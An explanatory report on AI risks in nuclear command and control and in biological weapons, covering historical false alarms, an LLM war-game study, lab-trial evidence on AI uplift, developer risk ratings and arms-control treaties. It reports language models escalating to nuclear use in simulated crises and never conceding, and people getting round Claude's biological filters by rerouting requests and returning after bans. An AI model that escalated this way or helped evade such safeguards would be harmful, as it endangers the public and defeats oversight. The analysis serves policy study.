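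On 3 June 1980, American screens again showed incoming missiles, and the number of missiles kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors had again detected no missiles, and officers called off the alert. Engineers traced the fault to a failed computer chip, worth less than a dollar, which had been inserting the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. A similar false alarm followed three days later.

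In these cases the sensors were working, and the fault was between the sensors and the screens. Officers found it because they could still check directly with the staff at the sensor stations.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to catch because the error came from the satellites. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty near Moscow when Oko, the Soviet early-warning system, reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket engines. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said that he did not expect the Americans to start a war with only five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. SIPRI cites the incident to illustrate the danger of relying on immature or poorly tested systems.

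Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have caught the error without him. He was also not certain he was right. A small first strike aimed at Soviet leaders would have looked much like what he saw. But he had knowledge that the satellite system lacked about how a war would probably start and how far to trust new equipment. Agahi makes the same distinction for modern AI, which may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

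These cases do not give a success rate for human judgement. No false alarm has ever led to a nuclear launch, so the record contains only alarms that people caught in time.

### Why most alarms would be false

Most alarms from even a very accurate warning system would be false, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system checks for an attack once a minute, and that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10 million per check. The system catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm once in 100,000 checks.

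Over 10 billion checks, there would be 1,000 real attacks, and the system would catch 990 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms, so about 99% of its alarms would be false.

A year has 525,600 minutes, which gives about five false alarms a year. An officer who rejects 90% of them passes on about one every two years. An officer with *automation bias*, a tendency to defer to a machine's advice even when there are reasons to doubt it, might reject only 30% and pass nearly four a year up the chain of command. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, but the second sends seven times as many false warnings to the country's leaders.

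The table also includes two improved versions of the system. All its numbers are invented, and it assumes that the officer passes on every real alarm.

| System and officer | False alarms per year | Share rejected by the officer | False alarms passed on per year | Share of passed-on alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, careful officer | 5.3 | 90% | 0.5 | 9% |
| Original system, deferential officer | 5.3 | 30% | 3.7 | 1.4% |
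| Half as many false alarms, deferential officer | 2.6 | 30% | 1.8 | 3% |
| One-tenth as many false alarms, deferential officer | 0.5 | 30% | 0.4 | 12% |

Better software can therefore make up for a less careful officer, but only if it is much better. In this example, it would have to cut false alarms by a factor of seven to keep the number of false warnings reaching leaders from rising. If it only halved false alarms, and the officer stopped checking as a result, leaders would receive more false warnings than before.

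The example implies a real nuclear attack about once every 19 years, which favors the system because there has been none since 1945. If attacks were ten times rarer, only about 0.1% of alarms would be real.

An officer could also reject too many alarms. One who dismissed every alarm would never pass on a false one, but would miss a real attack. Governments that fear missing an attack may prefer a sensitive system and accept more false alarms.

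Adding a second, independent sensor helps much more than slightly improving the first. If two systems each checked once a minute and gave a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, for unrelated reasons, both would give one in the same minute about once in 19,000 years. If each system missed 1% of attacks, requiring both to agree would raise the share missed to about 2%. The United States similarly looks for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and radar.

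Real sensors are never fully independent, and AI could make them less so. If software combined the satellite and radar data into a single score, the officer would see only "attack, 97% confidence", and a mistake in the software would look like agreement between two sensors. The officers of 1979 and 1980 avoided this problem because they could compare their screens with the original data.

### How a person can decide and still lose control

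Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop noted a considerable literature on automation bias, in which people follow a machine's instructions even when they can see reasons not to. They also worried that staff who rely on AI lose the skill to work without it, and might panic if it failed. Other people ignore useful advice because it comes from a machine. Staff therefore have to learn when a system tends to be wrong, which is hard if the system almost never raises an alarm.

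Time also limits human control. Under a policy of *launch on warning*, a country fires its missiles before the incoming ones land, so leaders may have only minutes to decide. AI could give them more time by analysing the data faster, but only if the deadline for deciding does not move earlier. The Federation of American Scientists describes a risk that faster analysis will encourage faster decisions and speed up the whole conflict.

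A government can also gain time without AI. If it planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on its territory, it would not have to act on a warning alone. But it would need to be confident that enough of its forces would survive to retaliate, and some governments lack that confidence.

Leaders can also lose control through the information they receive. A president sees a few sentences, and whoever or whatever writes them can leave out doubts. Petrov's case could have reached Moscow as "five missiles launched" or as "five missiles reported by a new system, no radar confirmation". Both are accurate, but a leader might respond to them very differently. Shanahan adds that small errors could spread between connected systems, with each program treating another's output as fact. Some of these systems would be in conventional intelligence, outside NC3, where nobody would be checking for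 effects on nuclear decisions.

Agahi cites the American use of AI for targeting in the 2026 war against Iran as a warning, and points to the 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people. Whatever part software played in that strike, planners choosing a building to bomb usually have more time to check their information than officers responding to a missile warning.

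Another problem is the shortage of relevant data for training AI. A machine-learning system finds patterns in past examples, but there have been few nuclear crises and no nuclear missile attacks. SIPRI reports that this shortage is a common concern. Software can learn what a rocket looks like from the many test and space launches that militaries have recorded, but it has little basis for predicting whether a leader will start a nuclear war, because there is no comparable record of such decisions.

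Simulations can fill the gap, but the system then learns the assumptions of the people who wrote them. It may also fail when a real crisis differs from its training data (*distribution shift*), and an opponent could corrupt that data (*data poisoning*). Even experts often can't explain why a machine-learning system gave a particular answer, so a president's advisers might not discover these problems during a crisis.

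### What a simulated crisis shows about AI advice

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of 21 games in which language models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself. In each of the 329 turns, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention.

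The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the steps, but not the numbers Payne assigned to them. His best-known finding is that 95% of games, or 20 of the 21, "saw tactical nuclear use", meaning that at least one side reached a step numbered 450 or higher. Step 450 is a nuclear strike on a military target, but steps 850 and 950 are only threats of a strategic strike, so a game could count as nuclear use even if neither side fired a nuclear weapon. The paper also gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

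All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and a simulated accident raised it to the highest one. No model chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession, even when losing.

The rules explain some of this. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and territory decided the winner. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. Accidents, which occurred in 86% of games, could escalate an action but never de-escalate it. In one scenario, the models were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action".

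The study had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have done better under the same rules. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That experiment is better evidence of a difference between models and people, although it used older models.

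A language model's behavior in a game is a poor guide to how a real command system would behave. Payne's models had no human advisers to overrule them, and their actions had no real consequences. They were general-purpose products that newer versions have since replaced. Payne writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions".

Payne's results are more useful as a warning about AI advice. GPT-5.2 reached step 450 or higher in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, a government that tested an AI adviser only in exercises without time pressure could misjudge what it would recommend with ten minutes left.

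### The case for AI in NC3

People already make mistakes in nuclear command, so AI should be compared with tired officers using old equipment. The most direct benefit of AI is better warning. Software that recognised sunlight on clouds could have stopped the 1983 alarm before it reached Petrov. In 1980, software that monitored the warning system itself might have caught that the screens showed missiles while the sensors detected none. Agahi also argues that, without help, analysts may be unable to process the growing volume of satellite and radar data quickly enough in a crisis.

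Even a few more minutes to decide would be valuable, because officers could call another radar station and a president could call the other side. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop also thought that AI could offset human biases by giving leaders a more balanced account of the facts. Payne's games are a reason for caution about using language models in this role, but they provide little evidence about software that only sorts radar tracks.

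AI could also strengthen cyber defence by watching networks for unusual activity around the clock. An intruder who altered warning data could cause a false alarm, and one who blocked communications could stop a president from ordering or cancelling an attack. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon is still working on AI for NC3 cybersecurity even though other nuclear uses of AI have a low priority. Such a tool would not advise anyone to launch, but it could still do harm by cutting off a legitimate connection that it misidentified as an intrusion. Attackers could also use AI themselves or try to deceive the defensive system.

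Shanahan sees some benefits outside a crisis, including safer and more reliable warheads and better monitoring of arms control agreements. But he concludes that the risks of much faster decisions or less human involvement in launches probably outweigh the benefits.

That conclusion is persuasive for launch decisions, but it does not rule out every other use. Much depends on whether AI adds a check or replaces one. If software warns an officer that a sensor may be faulty, and the officer can still see the original data, it adds a safeguard. If the same software removes suspicious signals before the officer sees them, it may hide a real attack. If it raises alarms that nobody can trace to a sensor, it recreates the problem of 1979 and makes it harder to detect.

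Governments would also need to compare AI with simpler options, such as another radar station or a slower launch policy. Participants in the February 2025 workshop knew of no American guidance or metrics for making that comparison.

### Perimeter and the temptation to delegate

The nearest precedent for handing nuclear decisions to a machine is Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", a Soviet system that entered service in 1985. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former senior White House official for arms control, mentions it as evidence that the issue is not new.

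Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the Soviet leadership. Former Soviet officers and designers said after the Cold War that leaders could switch it on during a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, while the system checked whether it could still reach the military high command. If the sensors detected explosions and the system could not reach the high command, authority would pass to a few officers in a protected bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit firing orders to the remaining nuclear forces. The designers considered a fully automatic version, but by most accounts the Soviet Union did not build it. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

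On this description, Perimeter has a human in the loop, because no launch could happen without the officers in the bunker. But they could not reach their superiors, they would know little beyond the sensor readings, and their training would incline them to launch. It would be hard to say that they controlled the decision in any useful sense.

Perimeter may also have made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who is sure retaliation will follow in any case has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Similar reasoning has had some American support. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2024 article by the analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin titled *America Needs a Dead Hand More Than Ever*.

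Payne describes experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that backing nuclear threats with automated systems may also make them more credible, because people have less control. A government might therefore see an advantage in appearing to automate, even if it has not. Its opponents could then assume the worst about its forces and prepare to act faster.

### When AI threatens the forces that would retaliate

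Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that the other could strike back after being attacked. Submarines and mobile missile launchers matter most for this because they are hard to find. AI could make them easier to find by combining satellite images, sonar recordings and other data that analysts could never search in full.

Shanahan considers this an especially destabilising use of AI. If a country believed an opponent could locate its submarines and launchers, it might fear losing them in a first strike and be tempted to fire first. SIPRI adds that such a country might adopt launch on warning, which would leave its leaders only minutes to decide whether to fire. The country might also build more weapons, or more kinds of weapons.

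China is an obvious example of a state whose nuclear forces could be vulnerable to AI-assisted tracking. Its arsenal is much smaller than the American one, its missile submarines are relatively noisy, and participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop said that American image recognition could threaten its mobile launchers. But AI could also help China hide its launchers, for example by tracking the systems that search for them. Reliable tracking of submarines across whole oceans is still only a possibility, and ChinaTalk lists transparent oceans among future developments.

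Some military planners want to go further and stop missiles before launch, an approach called "left of launch". The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, which is critical of the idea, reports that AI is becoming part of the systems used to predict a launch and disable the weapons beforehand. A government might regard this as missile defence, but the country whose weapons were about to be disabled would probably see it as the start of an attack.

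None of the promises about human control would stop a state from threatening its opponent's nuclear forces. Even if a person approved every search for a submarine and every cyberattack on a missile base, the opponent would still have reason to fear for its forces. It could then move to launch on warning without breaking its own promise. Limits on tracking would be difficult to write, because militaries use the same satellites and software to follow conventional forces, and inspectors could use them to verify arms control.

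## How strong is the evidence that AI makes biological weapons easier to build?

There is good evidence that AI models can answer difficult questions about virology, but much less evidence that they help people succeed in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial, which found no significant benefit for novices. The trial used models from mid-2025, and so few people in either group finished the laboratory tasks that it could easily have missed a benefit. No comparable trial has tested whether AI helps trained scientists or state programmes. AI developers nevertheless began adding special biological safeguards in 2025, and diplomats now cite the developers' reports of misuse.

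### Uplift for a novice, a scientist and a state

How much uplift AI gives depends on the person using it as well as on the model.

A novice lacks both knowledge and practice. AI could explain unfamiliar terms, plan the work and suggest what went wrong. This help matters because few people both want to commit a biological attack and have the skill to do it, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will give that skill to people who want to commit an attack but don't know how.

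A trained scientist can already do much of the laboratory work. AI could save her time or help her work in a related field, and she is more likely than a novice to notice when its advice is wrong.

A state programme has staff, laboratories, money and time. The Soviet Union employed thousands of people in its biological weapons programme long before modern AI. A state today might use AI to work faster or design something new, but whether it builds a biological weapon depends mainly on whether its government wants one.

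| Actor | Main obstacle | What AI could add | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Knowledge and laboratory skill | Explanations, plans, troubleshooting | One large laboratory trial, with 2025 models |
| Trained scientist | Time, and gaps in expertise | Speed, help in unfamiliar fields | Written tests and reports of use, but no comparable trial |
| State programme | Mostly the decision to pursue a weapon | Speed, new designs | A few company reports that do not establish intent |

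A result for one kind of actor therefore doesn't establish whether AI helps the others. A model that is often wrong may be useless to a novice, who follows the bad advice, but useful to a scientist, who discards it. A model that is reliable only on the basics would help the novice but not the scientist, who already knows them.

Some groups fall between these categories. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had both money and trained scientists. It had earlier tried to make biological weapons and failed. Better advice might have helped, but the failure also shows that recruiting educated people is not enough to make such weapons.

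### Chatbots and biological design tools

General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained mostly on text and answer questions in ordinary language. Biological design tools are trained on data such as genetic sequences or protein structures and produce new designs. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have used such tools to design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that kill bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These tools can be much smaller than a leading chatbot, so a policy that regulates only the largest models could miss them.

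A novice would struggle to judge or use what a design tool produces, so these tools probably matter more for scientists and states. That could change if a chatbot learned to operate the tools for its user. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that the combination may have abilities that separate tests of the chatbot and the tools would not reveal. The brief describes this possible risk but does not measure it. Hong and colleagues did not test the combination either, because they gave their participants general-purpose models.

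### What the laboratory trial found

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no experience of this kind of laboratory work. They worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All had four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

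The researchers' preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

These numbers are too small to rule out much. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% against 6.6%. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also says that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

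The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rate they saw without AI, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The null result is therefore fair evidence against a very large effect, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

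Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices could complete a task with the internet alone, about 28 would complete it with AI, though the true figure could plausibly be from 15 to 52. Under this model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

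This estimate is for one task, and multiplying it by itself for each further task would be wrong. For all three core tasks together, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

There were other signs that AI helped. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, although these are not independent evidence, because someone who is ahead at one step tends to be ahead at the next. In the first core task, a routine laboratory skill, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the AI group also finished about six days sooner.

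The trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to obtain materials. They did the tasks separately rather than as one project, and some tasks were simpler than the real work. The trial was harder than reality in other ways, because participants had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help. A ratio from this trial therefore does not estimate how much AI raises the chance of an attack.

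### Was it the advice or the lab work?

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by practice and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the RAND think tank. They looked at a core task that began with choosing which supplied materials to use, a choice a computer could make. In the original data, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials, but many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right approach,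 and 12 of those succeeded.

This changes where people seem to have failed. The success rate at the hands-on stage is 21% if 56 people reached it with a workable plan, but 41% if only 29 did. Those 29 may also have been more careful than the others, so better advice might not have raised everyone's success rate to 41%. Still, completing this task was the only one of the 22 steps at which the AI group was behind, which is what bad advice would produce.

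Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They conclude that a trial with newer models could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but they checked the models' advice, not whether novices could follow it.

Other SecureBio researchers think lab inexperience is a poor safeguard in any case. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet group learned a skill that the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But across the two groups, only about 6% of participants completed all three core tasks.

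### What independent tests of newer models show

As of early December 2026, no known laboratory trial has tested novices using 2026 models, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues treated such trials as still to come. Independent evidence on newer models comes mainly from written tests and from experts who put questions to the models.

The best-known test is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. In April 2025, Time's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. By May 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

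The same article reports that novices who took the test with help from AI scored only 28%. They may have used weaker models than the models that scored highest, so the figures are not directly comparable. But they suggest that people can fail to get good answers from a model that can give them, even when no laboratory work is involved.

In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria. The same month, two RAND scientists showed that commercial models could help with a difficult stage of this work. Neither result shows how many novices would succeed with that help.

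Some outside experts have been alarmed by what chatbots told them. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one had answered dangerous questions he had not thought to ask, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Even if the information is public, a chatbot could help a novice who is unable to find and combine it alone. But an expert's alarm does not show that it would, since Relman could recognise which answers were useful and a novice might not.

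Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in the autumn of 2026, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million committed by OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab should be able to test models more thoroughly than most outsiders can, but it will depend heavily on support from companies whose products it is supposed to make safer.

### How developers rate their own models

In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI said it was doing so as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level. Its framework at the time compared a model with the tools available in 2021, so a new model could qualify even if it offered no more help than rival models already on the market.

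Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. The second, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's assessments, records that the company considered CB-1 "likely crossed" by Claude Mythos Preview and called the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that CB-2 had not been crossed, but said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

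These ratings do not contradict the trial. Hong and colleagues found that the data did not show a benefit, but thin evidence can fail to show a benefit and still leave a dangerous level of help possible. OpenAI decided that it could not rule out that level of help.

The ratings are still companies' judgements of their own products. A high rating can lose a company customers, because the safeguards that come with it also block legitimate scientists, but it signals that the model is powerful. Outsiders can check parts of the evidence. SecureBio writes tests that developers use, the AI Security Institute examines models, and some companies pay external experts to look for dangerous answers. But companies withhold many details for security reasons, so outsiders usually cannot repeat the whole assessment to check the rating.

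### The misuse that Anthropic reported

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions involved, and it does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

In the first case, a platform let researchers covertly use Claude from countries that Anthropic does not serve. Claude's filters blocked a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous, and the platform's developer later sent such requests to another company's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

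In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about similarly risky work. Because of the filters on stronger models, the researcher could use only Anthropic's weakest ones, which the company judged had given limited help, mainly with data analysis and planning. In the third, a customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a full grant application in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated purpose was to weaken a virus. The last two cases involved toxins with both medical and harmful uses. The filters allowed most of that work too, because Anthropic had designed them mainly to stop novices from making known weapons.

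All five cases therefore involve trained scientists, several with links to states, rather than the novices Hong and colleagues studied. The cases show that such scientists want to use American models and will evade controls to do so, but not that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat.

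Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check its report, because the chats and identities are secret. The National (2026) quotes a user on X who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable claims without asking questions. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the report's recommendation that companies offer advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. But it admitted that its filters had missed a good deal and that a banned operator had returned, and a company would not invent such failures to advertise its safeguards. In an interview for The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, stressed how ambiguous the cases were.

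### Why political concern can outrun the evidence

The possible harm is so large that even a small increase in its probability matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a biological attack that kills 10 million people, which averages to 1,000 deaths a year. If AI made the attack 1.42 times as likely, the average would rise to 1,420. A government could reasonably spend heavily to prevent that increase without waiting for a trial to reach statistical significance.

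But the answer depends heavily on the original chance, which nobody knows. If it were 1 in 10 million, the same increase would add less than one death a year on average. The size of the harm is a good reason to investigate, but not evidence that an attack is likely.

Models also change faster than researchers can run trials. A researcher who worked on the trial, writing for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, says that four new frontier models came out during it. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. It ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Studies of experts would be even harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define. The researcher suggests running large trials about twice a year and building safeguards before a trial reveals a danger.

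In the meantime, officials have to rely partly on forecasts. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that a serious bioweapon incident could happen within a year. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own. Forecasters have been wrong about this in both directions. Experts and experienced forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate in the trial, from 12% to 27%. Some lowered their estimates of the risk afterwards.

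Claims can also become stronger as people repeat them. On 23 September, less than two weeks after press coverage of Anthropic's report began, the Brazilian diplomat Frederico Meyer, who chairs the working group on the Biological Weapons Convention, cited the report at a seminar. According to the Russian news agency Prime's *Постпред Бразилии предупредил об угрозе создания биологического оружия* (2026), he said that Anthropic had prevented several attempts by AI to create biological weapons. Anthropic had described people using AI, and had not said they were trying to make weapons. The difference may have arisen in translation, but the Russian article would give readers a much more alarming idea of what had happened.

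A false belief of this kind could be dangerous in itself. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton applies the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that leaders act on their interpretation of ambiguous signals and tend to assume the worst about rivals. Paxton argues that if China came to believe the United States was seeking a decisive advantage in AI, it might also become more suspicious of American intentions in biology and respond with research it regards as defensive. Since research on vaccines and on weapons can look alike, the United States might then see a threat and expand its own work, even if neither country had wanted a weapon at the start.

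The first step has a precedent in 1969, when Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme and Soviet officials did not believe him. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later defected, recalled that he and his colleagues thought the Americans had only hidden their work better. The Soviet Union expanded its own programme in the 1970s, partly because of this suspicion.

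Paxton offers no evidence that China has reacted to AI in this way. He also notes that biological weapons are slower and less predictable than other weapons, so governments have a reason not to want them even if they think AI has made them easier to build. But his argument does not depend on how much uplift AI provides. A government that wrongly believed its rival had gained an advantage could start a programme even if every future trial found that AI made no difference.

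## What have states agreed about AI and biological weapons?

Nearly every country has promised in a binding treaty not to make biological weapons, and the promise covers weapons made with AI. Governments have not agreed on any way to check whether others are keeping that promise. Their newer statements about AI add little to the treaty, because most only name the danger.

### The ban that already exists

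The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. In *The Next 50 Years* (2025), the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls it the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban the production of an entire category of weapons. About 189 states belong to it, including every nuclear-armed state except Israel.

The treaty defines the ban by purpose, without a list of germs. A laboratory may keep a deadly virus to test a vaccine, but a state that keeps the same virus for an attack breaks the treaty. Specialists call this the *general purpose criterion*. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports from BWC meetings, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the criterion also covers pathogens and toxins nobody has discovered yet. Article I covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies equally to a virus found in an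 animal and one designed with software. At their review conferences in 2011 and 2016, the parties confirmed that the article applies to new developments in the life sciences and other relevant fields.

States agreed on a definition of biological weapons half a century ago and bound themselves to it by treaty, which puts them at the fourth of the five levels of agreement. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) concludes that the definition can cover future technology, and that the treaty's critical weakness is the difficulty of proving intent. By contrast, states share a principle of human control of nuclear weapons but have not agreed on a definition.

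The Biological Weapons Convention's ban does not cover AI models as such. A model that could help design a toxin is not itself a toxin, so a government does not break the treaty by letting a company sell such a model. Article IV requires each party to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory, but each government decides what prevention involves. The treaty does not require governments to make AI developers test their models.

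The treaty was also written mainly with governments in mind. The UN Security Council addressed private attackers in resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in April 2004. The resolution binds all UN members, including those outside the BWC. Member states may not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and they must pass and enforce laws against such attempts. They must also control related materials, a term that includes technology.

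Resolution 1540 is the existing law most relevant to the fear that AI will help terrorists build biological weapons, although it predates modern AI and doesn't mention it. The resolution calls for "appropriate" and "effective" laws but doesn't define those terms. Governments report to a Security Council committee, which can ask questions and arrange help but cannot carry out inspections.

### Why nobody inspects

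Negotiators left inspections out of the BWC in the early 1970s. The Soviet Union would not accept them, and Western governments thought biological weapons had so little military use that an unverified ban was better than none. The Soviet Union then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty, as Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

A party to the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can complain to the Security Council, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, alleging that the United States and Ukraine were working on biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. Britain, France and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

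The best chance to add inspectors came in the 1990s, when the parties began negotiating a protocol under which states would declare certain laboratories and accept visitors. In July 2001 Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, announced that the Bush administration could not support the draft and that redrafting would not fix it. He argued that visitors would probably miss a hidden programme and could expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies.

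The first half of that argument is hard to dismiss. Vaccine makers and weapons makers can use the same equipment, and a small team could work in an undeclared building. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) describes pathogen lists and facility inspections as "increasingly inadequate" now that AI and biotechnology have changed the field. But inspectors can be useful without catching every cheat, because a government hiding a weapons programme is more likely to contradict itself if it has to explain its staff, purchases and waste to outsiders.

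The American refusal ended the talks because they worked by consensus. Guthrie writes in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) that several delegations wanted to continue and could have done so without the consensus rule. The result would have been an inspection system without the United States, which had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries.

Verification then almost disappeared from the agenda for two decades. In *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, Revill (2024) describes a three-day discussion in December 2023 at which the parties moved beyond their old dispute. Experts can now use methods that were not available in 2001, including open-source information and microbial forensics, which traces where a microbe came from. Revill, who works on weapons of mass destruction at the UN's disarmament research institute, still sees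 a gap between what is technically possible and the views of member states.

For now, the parties rely mostly on the yearly reports they agreed in 1986 to exchange, which cover their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Many parties do not submit these reports, and nobody verifies the ones that are submitted.

### What governments have said about AI

Governments began to name AI as a biological danger in joint statements in 2023. At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration. In it they said they were "especially concerned" about risks in areas "such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". This was agreement at the first level, because the signatories named the same concern. They made no specific promise about biology, and the declaration doesn't mention biological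 weapons.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more precise in Seoul in May 2024. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They stressed the importance of acting consistently with the BWC and resolution 1540, which puts their statement at the second level. They also planned to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Shared thresholds would have defined severe risk, but the declaration from the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, did not set any. China had not signed the Seoul statement.

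The Blueprint for Action, a text on military AI that about 60 states endorsed later in 2024, also includes a sentence stressing the need to keep AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction to states or terrorists. China did not endorse that text either.

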